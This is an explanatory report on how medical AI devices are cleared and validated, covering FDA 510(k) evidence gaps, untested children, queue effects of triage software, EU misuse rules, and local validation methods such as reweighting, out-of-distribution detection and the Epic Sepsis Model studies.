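Most AI devices reach the American market through a route called 510(k). By the count in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Kim, 2026), 1,195 of 1,247 authorised AI devices (96%) did so. The maker has to show "substantial equivalence" to a predicate, a device already on the market, but doesn't have to show that the new device helps patients. Under the legal test Kim sets out, the new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. It must also have either the same technological characteristics, or different ones that leave it as safe and effective and raise no different questions of safety or effectiveness.

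The predicate may have been cleared through the same route, and so may its own predicate. Kim traced the chain behind WRDensity, AI software for assessing breast density that the FDA cleared in 2020, back through products without AI to 1991, where the FDA's records for it end. At each step, a maker compared its product with an earlier one. Nobody had to compare patients whose doctors used the product with patients whose doctors did not, so a device can come at the end of a long chain without anyone having measured its benefit.

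Kim also objects that two neural networks with the same design, unlike two catheters with the same design, may perform differently. In one experiment Kim cites, researchers repeatedly retrained a language model with different random starting values in its final layer, and its accuracy varied by tens of percentage points. Kim would let an AI device claim a predicate only after it had performed at least as well as the predicate on recent data not used in training. That would be a clear improvement, although a device could still match its predicate on adults and fail on children.

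Kim overstates the case, however, in writing that the 510(k) route has no testing requirements at all. Other researchers describe some required testing, and makers often submit accuracy figures. The FDA summaries for eight products that flag possible lung clots on CT scans all list a sensitivity and specificity above 80%, according to Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*. But it may be hard to tell which patients a product was tested on. Kim cites a review in which more than half of the validation studies behind authorised AI devices did not report even the number of patients.

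### Trials and the people they exclude

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for stronger evidence on every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, though the reviewers' own breakdown lists four of those trials as retrospective. Twelve devices had posted results and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. Only three cases had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as survival, serious illness or the ability to function. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure.

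The true number of outcome studies is probably higher than three. The reviewers found trials through links on the FDA's summary pages and searched the medical literature by product name, so they could have missed trials that began after clearance or studies that used another name. But even if they missed nine out of ten, only about 2% of devices would have an outcome study. Not every device needs one, and a good accuracy study may be enough for software that measures the volume of an organ. The case for an outcome trial is much stronger when the software changes who gets treatment or how soon, because an accurate answer can still lead to a worse decision.

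The trials also excluded many patients whom hospitals treat. Five of the 12 cardiovascular trials excluded pregnant women, as did one of the three radiology trials. Abulibdeh and colleagues report these as 42% and 33%, but percentages based on so few trials are imprecise. A hospital may still use the same heart monitor on a pregnant woman in an emergency, when an accurate reading matters most. Nearly all the trials excluded children, and some excluded people who did not speak English or who had a mental impairment. Only nine trials reported results for any subgroup, and none reported them by language.

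A trial's entry in the public registry includes its exclusion criteria, so a hospital can copy them into its list of untested groups. For the 1,323 devices without a registered trial, the hospital has to ask the maker.

Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that makers test on diverse existing data before clearance, then run a prospective study of at least 500 patients, and finally an outcome trial of at least 2,000 with planned subgroup analyses. Even the largest of these would provide little evidence about a small group. If 1% of the patients in a trial of 2,000 were pregnant, that would be only 20 patients, perhaps two or three of them with the disease.

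### Children: few labels and less testing

For *US FDA Approval of Pediatric Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (2024), Brewster, Nagy and colleagues read the approval documents of 876 devices that the FDA had authorised by March 2024, checking both the labels and the validation data for children. Only 149 devices had a label covering people under 18. Another 292 were explicitly limited to adults, and the documents for the remaining 435 did not mention use in children.

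| Children in the validation data? | Devices labelled for children | All other devices |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 28 | 12 |
| No | 22 | 165 |
| Not reported or unclear | 99 | 550 |
| Total | 149 | 727 |

A paediatric label is therefore poor evidence of paediatric testing. The documents confirm testing on children for fewer than one in five of the devices labelled for them, and another 22 had data from adults only. Some of the 99 unclear devices were probably tested on children, because a device counted as unclear if its maker reported only an average age. The FDA doesn't require makers to disclose whether they tested on children. It also applies "paediatric" to anyone under 22, so a hospital that treats infants needs to know the actual ages of the patients in the test data.

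Laborie and colleagues cite a much lower count, in which only four of 213 radiology devices had a clear paediatric label, compared with the 119 of 667 that Brewster and colleagues found. The two counts cover different lists of products and probably used different standards. A brief mention of children in an approval document may have met one standard but been too vague for the other.

The Laborie review, in which 18 of 20 studies reported worse performance in children, also helps a hospital judge which gaps are dangerous, because the loss depended heavily on age and task. In one study, a model trained on adults outlined organs on CT scans. Its overlap with experts' outlines (0 is none and 1 is perfect) was 0.80–0.92 in adults, depending on the organ, but 0.07–0.65 in children aged two or younger. Software reported to find up to 94% of spinal fractures in adults found only 18% in children.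 In a later study of similar software, the researchers explained that children's vertebrae are often slightly wedge-shaped, a shape that is hard to tell apart from a mild fracture.

Clinical AI can also perform poorly on older children. A commercial detector of lung nodules found 39% of the nodules in patients aged 12 to 18 on thin CT slices and 26% on thicker ones. When the researchers excluded nodules smaller than the software was designed to find, these figures rose to 68% and 49%, so much of the failure came from a size limit in the product's specification. Children's nodules tend to be small, averaging 5.4 mm in another study compared with 11 mm in adults, so a careful buyer could have predicted part of the problem from the product's documents.

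Adjusting an adult system may not be enough to make it work for children. When a Korean team lowered the operating thresholds of the Lunit chest X-ray software, its sensitivity for a collapsed lung in children aged two or younger rose only from 0.5 to 0.6. Adding children's scans to the training data worked much better for the organ-outlining model, which then reached 0.79–0.97 in every age group.

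A patient's position can matter more than their age. Commercial software that outlines organs before radiotherapy to the head and neck did about equally well in children and adults, but it failed badly in both when patients lay face down or with their heads turned. For some organs, the overlap was as low as 0.0–0.1. A hospital that checked only for differences by age would have missed these failures.

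### When a case falls outside the question

A system's coverage of diseases and body parts can also have gaps. In *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*, Shelmerdine, Martin and colleagues (2022) tested Smarturgences, a commercial product from the French company Milvue, on ten mock versions of a British radiology exam. Each exam had 30 X-rays from adults and children, about half of them normal, and the pass mark was 90%. Twenty-six radiologists who had recently passed the real exam took the same tests.

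Smarturgences looks for seven findings, such as fractures and collapsed lungs, on X-rays of the chest, limbs and joints. Its certification does not cover the skull, spine or abdomen, and the software gave no result for 41 of the 300 X-rays. The researchers scored those 41 X-rays in four ways.

| Treatment of the 41 unreadable images | Accuracy | Exams passed, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 79.5% | 2 |
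| Counted as "normal" answers | 77.3% | 1 |
| Counted as "abnormal" answers | 73.7% | 1 |
| Counted as wrong | 68.7% | 0 |

(The paper's text gives no passes for the third method, but its results include a score of 96.7% on one exam.) The radiologists averaged about 85% and typically passed four exams. The software's answers are the same in every row, so the gap of nearly 11 percentage points comes only from the scoring. A clinic that has to deal with every patient is closer to the bottom row than the top one, as with the rejected eye photographs in Thailand.

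The software should have rejected 42 images but gave a result for one, marking a possible collapsed lung on a normal X-ray of a child's abdomen.

The software made a more worrying error on an image it did accept. An adult's pelvic X-ray showed Paget's disease, which had thickened and enlarged the bone, and 25 of the 26 radiologists recognised it. The software classified the image as normal because Paget's disease is not one of its seven findings. Even a perfect detector of those findings would have found nothing, and the result would have counted as correct in a validation study limited to them. "Normal" meant only that the seven findings were absent, but a doctor without radiology training could easily take it to mean that the pelvis was healthy.

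Even specialists may expect too much of AI. The radiologists predicted that it would do about as well as they did, but it came 26th out of 27 on the images it could read. The comparison is somewhat harsh on the software, because the mock exams were probably harder than the real one and Milvue sells it as an aid for doctors. Newer versions may do better, but any product with a fixed list of findings can repeat the Paget's error.

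### Harm to patients who wait longer

Patients can also be harmed when a hospital uses a system exactly as intended. Many hospitals read scans in order of arrival. Triage software moves the scans it flags to the front of the queue, which delays the others. If each scan takes 15 minutes to read and the software misses a bleed in the patient who is next in line, three flagged scans moved ahead of that patient add 45 minutes to the wait. This can happen even if all three flags are correct and the software is as sensitive as its maker claimed.

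FDA researchers modelled these queues in *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2024). Their model divides scans into three classes, read in this order: emergencies that interrupt the radiologist, scans that the software flags, and all the others. It estimates the average time saved for patients with the disease, based on the software's accuracy, how common the disease is, how often scans arrive, how long they take to read, and how many radiologists are working.

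A simplified version, with one radiologist and no emergencies, shows who gains and who loses. Under standard assumptions about random arrivals and reading times, the average waits are:

wait if flagged = R / (1 − f × u)

wait if not flagged = R / ((1 − f × u) × (1 − u))

Here u is the share of time the radiologist is busy, f is the share of scans flagged, and R is the average time until the radiologist finishes the scan in progress. The table assumes an average reading time of 15 minutes and a radiologist who is busy 80% of the time, which makes R 12 minutes. One patient in ten has the disease, and the software's sensitivity is 90%.

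| Average wait in minutes | In order of arrival | Triage, specificity 90% | Triage, specificity 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients | – | 14 | 17 |
| Unflagged patients | – | 70 | 84 |
| All patients with the disease | 60 | 20 | 24 |
| All patients | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The software does not make anyone read faster, so the average wait for all patients stays at 60 minutes. It only moves waiting time from some patients to others. This is usually a good trade. At a specificity of 90%, nine out of ten patients with the disease are seen about 46 minutes sooner, while the tenth waits about 10 minutes longer. But the average saving of 40 minutes for patients with the disease does not show the tenth patient's longer wait. It also leaves out anyone with an emergency the software does not look for, such as a torn artery in a queue sorted for lung clots.

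False alarms in one group of patients can also delay care for everyone else in the queue. If specificity falls to 70%, unflagged patients wait 24 minutes longer than they would without the software. Specificity can fall that far in a new population, as it did with the neck-fracture software in older trauma patients.

The time saved in practice varies widely. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (2026) summarises a review by Momin and colleagues of 38 studies, in which reports came an average of 20.5 minutes sooner for stroke but only 4.3 minutes sooner for bleeding in the skull. Software that reordered the list cut the time to a report by 43.7%, compared with 7.6% for software that only sent a notification. Reordering saves more time but pushes other patients back, so it has the greater need for a safeguard. There is still no settled way to protect a patient whom the software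 wrongly moves down the list, but one simple precaution would be a maximum wait, after which an unflagged scan goes to the front.

Children are at particular risk. Laborie and colleagues report a 2022 warning from the American College of Radiology that triage tools trained on adults could move children with important findings down the list. Obeying the software's age limit would not fully solve this, because if adults and children share a single queue, flagged adults still move ahead of every child.

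### Foreseeable misuse in EU law

Since May 2021, Annex I of the EU's Medical Device Regulation has required manufacturers to assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as those of the intended use. The EU's AI Act defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, so it need not be careless. Running adult chest X-ray software on a child in a busy emergency department almost certainly qualifies.

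Annex I requires manufacturers to reduce a risk first through safe design, then through protective measures such as alarms, and only then through warnings and training. A manufacturer that only prints an age limit in the manual is relying on the weakest of these remedies. X-ray files normally include the patient's date of birth or age, so the software could check this and reject an X-ray of a two-year-old.

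The AI Act contains a similar duty for high-risk systems, but it does not yet apply to medical devices. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The EU postponed the date partly because the technical standards were not ready, and by October 2026 only one of them had appeared.

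Even that date is uncertain for medical devices. The EU is also revising its device law, and in September 2026 the association of German testing bodies warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* that the revision could take medical devices out of the AI Act. *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union* (Semedo, Valpaços and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 articles and found frequent complaints that the two laws overlap and differ in their approach to risk management. For now, a European hospital should rely on the device regulation, and can ask the manufacturer which kinds of misuse it assessed. However, these duties fall on the manufacturer and do not determine whether a clinician may go ahead anyway.

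### Who should decide about off-label use

In the United States, clinicians may use a device off-label once the FDA has authorised it. Davis (2024) argues in *Regulating the Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* that the FDA has failed to consider what this means for AI, and calls for binding federal rules supported by state and private regulation. The three main options are to forbid off-label use, leave it to clinicians as with drugs, or allow it where there is local evidence.

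A ban on off-label use would have protected the infants whose normal thymus the Lunit software marked as diseased. But it would also rule out tools that work, such as the thyroid ultrasound model that performed about as well in children as in adults. Its maker would have to apply for a new authorisation, which may not be worth the cost for a small market. Only 29 of 139 intended-use statements include a patient population, so a ban would also be hard to enforce because nobody could tell where off-label use began. A ban makes most sense for groups in which researchers have already shown that a system fails, and the maker could build those restrictions into the software.

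Off-label use is a normal and often essential part of medicine, especially for children, which is a reason to leave the decision to clinicians. This reason is weaker for AI devices than for drugs. As Kim points out, clinical trials establish a drug's safe doses, which gives doctors some limits to work within. AI devices have no equivalent. Doctors can also reason about a simple device from its structure, for example by checking that a catheter is narrow enough for a different vein. Krishnamoorthy, Sjoding and Wiens, whose work Kim discusses, call this mechanistic evaluation and consider it possible only when people understand how a system reaches its answers. It could work for a short formula such as T-MACS but not for a large neural network.

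Individual experience is unlikely to fill the gap. A doctor who sees six children with pneumonia in a winter may not notice that the software missed two of them, particularly if nobody checks later. Doctors who rely on the software because no radiologist is available also cannot catch many of the errors that a radiologist examining every image could.

Off-label use can also develop without anyone deciding on it. Kim gives the example of Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke, which is authorised only to alert doctors to scans that may show a stroke. If its alerts are usually right, doctors may begin to treat them as a diagnosis and the absence of an alert as reassurance. Nobody would have tested the device for either use. Kim would let the FDA refuse clearance when a device can do more than its maker claims. That seems too broad, because almost any triage tool could serve as a diagnostic one.

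Requiring local evidence addresses the problem that nobody knows how the system performs in the new group, but a small hospital may have too few patients to measure this precisely. If a system detects the disease in 18 of 20 children who have it, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. Small hospitals would need to pool their results, and even that might not be enough for very rare conditions.

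Requiring local evidence is still the best general rule for planned, repeated use. A hospital that routinely runs adult software on children should test it on them, because it has the time and the patients to do so. A clinician facing a single unusual patient cannot wait for a study, and should be free to look at the output as long as they do not take a negative result as reassurance.

### Questions to ask before buying

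- Which patients, settings and users does the intended-use statement cover, and which of our patients does it leave out?
- How many people in each of those missing groups did the maker test, at what exact ages, and what were the results for them alone?
- Whom did the trials exclude?
- Has anyone measured whether patients do better when clinicians use the system, or only how accurate it is?
- What appears on the screen when a patient has a disease the system does not look for?
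- How did the accuracy figures treat images that the system could not read?
- Can the software check a patient's age and the body part, and refuse to give a result?
- If it reorders a queue, how much longer do unflagged patients wait, and is there a maximum?
- Which kinds of misuse did the maker assess, and can we see that assessment?
- Who in our hospital can approve off-label use, and what evidence would they need?

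## Judging whether existing evidence applies to new patients

A hospital often has to judge an AI system that nobody has tested on patients like its own. Results from elsewhere can still help if the hospital knows how the tested patients differ from its own and whether those differences affect how often the system is wrong. Software can make a similar comparison for individual patients just before a clinician uses the system.

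### Describing the validation gap

There is always some validation gap between the patients an AI was tested on and a hospital's own patients, if only because the hospital uses the AI after it was tested. Sperrin and colleagues recommend describing this gap either in words or with a statistical model.

A written description compares the two settings, the mix of patients, and the rules about who could take part. *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* (Alpers and Westphal, 2026) provides a more detailed checklist. It covers the clinical context (country, hospital, period, equipment and procedures), the patients, technical requirements such as how complete each record must be, and what happens after the prediction. The paper's example is a model of early death after stroke, built on data from a trial that assigned aspirin and heparin at random.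 In ordinary care doctors choose the treatment, so the predictions could be wrong even for patients who would have qualified for the trial. Researchers often leave out this kind of detail. Of 90 publications from 2021 that appeared to include an external validation, only 50 specified the kind of transfer being tested, such as to another site or a later period.

The statistical description uses a membership model. Researchers pool the records of both populations and train a model to predict which population each patient comes from. If its AUROC is near 0.5, the two groups are indistinguishable on the recorded variables, and if it is near 1, they hardly overlap. A basic membership model needs only the same measurements from the new hospital, not diagnoses. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (2024) repeats a recommendation that every external validation should measure how related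 the two populations are, with this or a similar method.

A large gap between patient groups does not necessarily mean poor performance. In *Pitfalls of single-study external validation*, de Winkel, Maas and colleagues (2024) used data from 11,931 patients in 14 studies of bleeding around the brain from a burst aneurysm. They repeatedly built a model to predict recovery on 13 of the studies and tested it on the one left out. Membership models could distinguish patients in two studies, SHOP and IMASH, from the rest fairly well, but the recovery model performed best in SHOP (AUROC 0.84) and worst in IMASH (0.52). Patients from Leeds looked more like the others, but the AUROC there was only 0.66, an imprecise figure based on 117 patients.

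A membership model detects every recorded difference, including those that have no effect on the system's errors. *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021) calls a characteristic a "prediction error modifier" if the size of the errors varies with it. Age is clearly one for the Lunit chest X-ray software. A hospital should look for differences in prediction error modifiers first.

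### Reweighting a result

If a test reports results separately for each kind of patient, a hospital can recombine them in the proportions it expects among its own patients. Let m(x) be the system's result for patients of type x, such as the share of cases it finds. Let p_validation(x) and p_target(x) be the share of patients of that type in the test and in the new population. Then:

result in the test = sum over all types of p_validation(x) × m(x)

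result in the new population = sum over all types of p_target(x) × m(x)

Multiplying and dividing the second line by p_validation(x) changes nothing, but it turns the line into an average over the tested patients:

result in the new population = sum over all types of p_validation(x) × [p_target(x) / p_validation(x)] × m(x)

The ratio in square brackets is the weight given to each tested patient. If a type of patient is three times as common in the new population as in the tested one, each tested patient of that type counts three times.

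Suppose a system finds 95% of cases in typical patients and 50% in an atypical group. The test included 2,000 patients with the disease, of whom 1% were atypical. At a new hospital, 30% of patients with the disease are atypical.

| | Typical | Atypical | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in the test | 1,980 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Cases found | 1,881 | 10 | 1,891 (94.6%) |
| Weight | 0.70 / 0.99 = 0.71 | 0.30 / 0.01 = 30 | |
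| Cases after weighting | 1,400 | 600 | 2,000 |
| Found after weighting | 1,330 | 300 | 1,630 (81.5%) |

The new hospital should expect the system to miss 18.5% of cases, more than three times the 5.4% in the test, even though the system is no worse for either kind of patient. But this estimate depends heavily on the 20 atypical cases in the test. The system found 10 of them, so its true sensitivity in that group could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%, which puts the new hospital's overall sensitivity between about 75% and 88%. Large weights are a useful warning because they show where the hospital is relying on very few tested patients.

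Patients usually differ in too many ways to sort them into a few types. A membership model solves this, because its output gives the ratio directly:

p_target(x) / p_validation(x) = [probability of target / probability of validation] × (number of validation patients / number of target patients)

If the two samples are the same size and the membership model gives a tested patient an 80% chance of coming from the new population, that patient's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

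Sensitivity is an average over patients with the disease, so the weights must reflect the mix among those patients. A hospital without diagnoses knows only the mix among all its patients, which may be different. If 30% of all its patients are atypical, they make up 30% of its cases only if the disease is equally common in atypical and typical patients. Steingrimsson and colleagues' method avoids this problem because it is derived for errors averaged over all patients.

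Developers can use the same weights both to judge models and to build them. *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models* (2025) describes a method that gives more weight to the development patients who most resemble the target population. The researchers also cap or scale the weights to control how much usable data remains, and they recalibrate the finished model.

### Where reweighting fails

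The method works only if the test included every kind of patient found in the new population, and if patients with the same recorded findings have the same chance of disease in both groups.

If the test left out a group entirely, p_validation(x) is zero and calculating the weight would mean dividing by zero, so no calculation can turn a test on adults into a result for infants. This failure may be hard to see because a membership model rarely gives a probability of exactly zero. It might instead give enormous weights to a few 19-year-olds and produce a plausible figure for children based on them. A hospital should therefore check for missing groups before it calculates anything.

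The other condition is that patients with the same findings are equally likely to have the disease in both populations. The same cough and fever are more likely to mean tuberculosis in a city where it is common, and a membership model given only the cough and fever would not detect this difference. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, point out that nobody can test this condition without knowing who in the new population has the disease. To calculate how much a failure of the condition would matter, they suggest multiplying the odds of disease for every set of findings by some factor and recalculating the system's performance.

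Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for a patient, and this is correct where researchers tested the model. The expected squared error is 0.09. If the odds are higher by a factor of two at the new hospital, the true risk is about 18% and the expected squared error is 0.16. Analysts can rule out a factor that implies an implausible number of cases, such as one that would mean 40% of the hospital's patients have the disease when its doctors are confident that the figure is nearer 15%.

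The recovery model performed poorly in the IMASH study, where patients with very different predicted outcomes fared almost alike. De Winkel and colleagues attribute the low AUROC to the mix of patients, but their own figures suggest otherwise, because the model would have reached 0.78 with that mix if its predictions had been right. Missing data may partly explain the poor performance, since IMASH had no information on the size or location of the aneurysm, two of the model's six predictors.

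The Dutch heart-valve study by Azizmalayeri and colleagues is a milder example. They modeled death within 30 days of receiving a new valve through a catheter, using data from the five hospitals with the most patients (10,693 in total). Each time, they built the model on four hospitals and tested it on the fifth. At four of the hospitals, the model did worse than in its internal validation. They then weighted each hospital's patients to resemble those at the other four. The gap shrank or disappeared at three hospitals, so differences between patients probably explained most of it, but it remained at Hospital 5. Mortality there was 2.7%, compared with 3.4% at the other hospitals, and weighting raised it only to 2.8%. Patients with the same recorded characteristics apparently died less often at Hospital 5, so a model built elsewhere would have overestimated their risk, and no weighting on those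 characteristics could have corrected it.

### Checking one patient at a time

Reweighting estimates a model's average performance across a hospital's patients, but a clinician wants to know whether to trust the output for a particular patient. Out-of-distribution detection scores how much each new case differs from the model's training data and raises a warning if the score passes a threshold. There are several ways to calculate the score.

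A distance method measures how far a new patient is from those in the development data. The simplest version finds the most similar earlier patients. Another, the Mahalanobis distance, accounts for how measurements normally vary together. Suppose height and weight have a correlation of 0.8. Someone two standard deviations above average in both has a distance of 2.1, which is not very unusual. Someone two standard deviations above average in height but two below in weight has a distance of 6.3, although each measurement is just as far from average as in the first case.

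A density method estimates how common each combination of measurements is and flags the rare ones. A generative model learns the structure of the data well enough to reproduce it. For medical records, the usual generative model is an autoencoder, a network that compresses each record into a few numbers and then rebuilds the record from them. It rebuilds familiar records accurately but unfamiliar ones badly, so the size of the error can serve as the score.

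Azizmalayeri and colleagues prefer an autoencoder to a membership model for comparing patients. In a simulation, simple membership models sometimes rated a case as more similar the further it was from the real data, because they only fit a line that separates two groups. An autoencoder also needs only the development data, so a developer can train it once and send it to every hospital without sharing patient records. With membership models, each new hospital needs its own model and access to the development data.

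In the heart-valve study, a patient counted as dissimilar if the autoencoder scored them higher than 90% of the development patients. The model's predictions were much worse for dissimilar patients at all five hospitals. At Hospital 4, the error rose slowly as patients became less familiar, then jumped for the least familiar tenth. Dissimilar patients made up a substantial share at Hospitals 1, 4 and 5, so the researchers would adapt the model to them there. At Hospitals 2 and 3 there were few, so the researchers would use the model unchanged and withhold its predictions for those patients.

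These results probably exaggerate the difference. The main measure was the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted risk and the outcome. It worsens when deaths are more common, even if the predictions are as good as they can be. A model that correctly gives every patient a 3% risk scores 0.029, and one that correctly gives every patient a 6% risk scores 0.056. If dissimilar patients were also sicker, their scores would be worse for that reason alone. However, the two groups also differed in AUROC, which does not have this problem.

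### How well the detectors work

Detectors are good at spotting cases that are obviously different but poor at spotting subtle differences. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) compared 24 detectors on two American databases of intensive-care patients. The table shows results for the larger database, eICU, which has 54,826 patients. The AUROC here is the chance that a detector gives an unfamiliar patient a higher score than a familiar one. The last column shows results for a popular shortcut, which treats a case as unfamiliar when the prediction model is unsure. The model here is a simple neural network that predicts death.

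| Familiar patients | Unfamiliar patients | Best detector | Model's own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | The other database | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| White patients | Other ethnic groups | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Over 70 | 70 or younger | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| eICU | The same, with one measurement multiplied by 10 | 0.84 | 0.41 |

The results for age and ethnicity may be less alarming than they look, because the groups overlap. A 69-year-old in intensive care can have similar blood pressure and blood tests to a 71-year-old. The last row is more concerning. A tenfold error, such as a result entered in the wrong units, is a clear difference, yet even the best detector ranked an altered record below a normal one about 16% of the time.

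A model's confidence was no better than guessing at identifying unfamiliar patients, and sometimes much worse. When the second database supplied the familiar patients and eICU the unfamiliar ones, this method had an AUROC of 0.13, so the network was usually more confident about the unfamiliar patients. Clinicians should not take a high percentage on the screen as a sign that a patient resembles the familiar ones.

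Tests on images had similar results. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 detectors on 14 sets of images from tumour slides, keyhole surgery and brain scans. On the harder unfamiliar images, the best detector had an average AUROC of 0.96 and the runner-up 0.81. The best detector had an advantage because its method includes tuning on examples of unfamiliar images. It also seems to have relied largely on differences in how the images were made. It was nearly perfect on slides that differed in species, cell type, scanner and laboratory, but much worse on slides from the original scanner and laboratory that showed a different type of cell. A hospital using it might be warned about every image from a new scanner but never about an unfamiliar disease.

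Confidence was misleading here too. A network trained to name surgical instruments in gallbladder operations was 79% confident on average when it labelled something a "grasper". Its average confidence in that label rose to 94% on images of robotic surgery on pigs, which showed instruments absent from its training data. Another network that separated healthy brains from those with Alzheimer's disease was about as confident in the label "normal" on scans with stroke damage as on familiar scans.

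If a hospital already knows about a gap, a fixed rule such as an age check is better than a detector. Detectors are more useful for differences that nobody thought to list.

### The Paragon proposal

*Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Coleman, 2026) proposes making such checks a routine part of using AI on medical images. The paper, published by the Paragon Health Institute, an American health policy organisation, calls this Digital Similarity Analysis. Before a clinician uses a device, separate software would compare the patient's image with the images the maker used to train and test the device.

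The result would be a score that combines four measures: how similar the image is to the training images overall, what share of the training images closely resemble it, how similar it is to the test images overall, and how closely it matches the nearest test image. The test images would count for more because the maker used them to check that the device works. The comparison would run on the maker's premises or in a secure cloud service, so the maker would not have to publish its images. Taking part would be voluntary.

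If the software reported that an image was an outlier, the clinician could get a second check of the device's output, use the output with less confidence, or not use the device.

Coleman argues that the alternatives to a similarity check are worse. Independent certification is expensive, so rural hospitals might not be able to afford it, and it gives the same verdict for every patient. A doctor could read a description of the training data before each use, but doctors often ignore even drug labels. The similarity check would also catch differences caused by the scanner or the technician, which a table of patients' ages and ethnic groups would not show.

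The proposal is so far only a design. Coleman lists existing image-comparison methods that could form part of it and acknowledges that only experiments can determine how dissimilar an image must be to justify a warning. The software would compare general visual features instead of the ones the device uses, because makers keep those secret. This looks risky because a small tumour changes very little of an X-ray, so two images could be almost identical by a general measure even though only one shows a tumour.

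### What a warning is worth

The SHOP study shows that unusual patients often get correct results. Coleman accepts this and says that a warning means the device's data contained few images like the patient's, not that the device will fail. That is a fair reply, but it leaves the clinician unsure how to respond to a warning.

Suppose, for example, that 50 of a hospital's 1,000 patients are unlike those in the development data, and the device is wrong for 20% of them and 5% of everyone else. The detector flags all 50, but it also flags 10% of the other 950, as the threshold in the heart-valve study did, which adds 95 warnings. Of the 145 patients with a warning, about 15 would get a wrong result and 130 a correct one. Of the 855 without a warning, about 43 would get a wrong result.

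In this example, a warning means that the risk of an error is 10% rather than 5%. That is a good reason for a second check, but not for avoiding the device altogether, since nine out of ten of those patients would have had a correct result. Clinicians may also start to ignore warnings if they see that the device was right in most of these cases.

The screen should never present the absence of a warning as a sign that the result is safe. In the example, nearly three quarters of the errors occur in patients without a warning, even though the imaginary detector never misses an unfamiliar patient. A real detector would miss some. No detector that looks only at the patient's data could have found the problem at Hospital 5, where familiar-looking patients had a different risk. Coleman does not claim that the check would remove all uncertainty, and also supports monitoring of devices after they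 reach the market.

Warnings could also go mostly to minority patients. If a group is rare in the training images and its members' images look different, they will get more warnings. If a hospital responds by switching the device off, they will get less of whatever benefit it offers. Paragon Health Institute responds that the check examines each image, not the patient's group. The hospital would still use the device for a patient from a rare group whose image resembles the training data, whereas a rule based on group membership would exclude the whole group. The check could also protect an unusual patient in a well-represented group, whom such a rule would miss.

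Coleman also draws on the bioethicists Robert Vandersluis and Julian Savulescu, who defend "selective deployment", or using a system only for groups in which it works well. If a breast cancer model was built on women's data, they would offer it to women and withhold it from men instead of making everyone wait for more data on men. They found the case for selective deployment less clear for a skin disease model that raised more false alarms in people with darker skin, because those false alarms also led to more specialist care.

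Comparing individual images is fairer than excluding whole groups, but warnings may still fall unevenly across groups. In the intensive-care benchmark, detectors could barely distinguish ethnic groups, so their warnings would not have fallen heavily on minorities, but they also would not have protected a minority for whom the model worked badly. The result could be very different on other data, such as photographs of skin. Before switching a detector on, a hospital can run it on past cases and count the warnings in each group. It should also decide in advance who will read the flagged images and how quickly, because a warning does little harm if a radiologist reads the image promptly but may do a great deal if the patient has to join the back of the queue.

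## Testing the system on local patients before use

Comparing patient records can suggest whether a system will work at a new hospital, but the hospital has to test it on its own patients to learn how often it is wrong. In a local validation, the hospital first defines the question, chooses the patients, decides how to establish who had the disease, and calculates how many patients it needs. It then measures the system's performance, sets a threshold, runs the system without showing clinicians its output, and decides whether to adopt, adjust, or refuse it.

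The Epic Sepsis Model is a useful example because many hospitals have tested it and their results differ widely. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems builds the model into its electronic health record software. Every 15 minutes the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and staff receive an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chose.

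### Two versions of the model

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018 and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 at three sites. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and measured an AUROC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021). At a threshold of 6, the model flagged only a third of the patients who developed sepsis, and 88% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

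A later review, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026), supported the Michigan result. It calculated a pooled AUROC of 0.65 across 11 sites. Individual sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range. However, nine of the 11 sites came from a single study.

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and a hospital can retrain it on its own records. By August 2025, organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 adult encounters (emergency visits or hospital stays) at four American health systems, all of which had retrained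 it locally. To compare the sites, they set each site's threshold so that the model flagged 60% of the encounters with sepsis.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters tested | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
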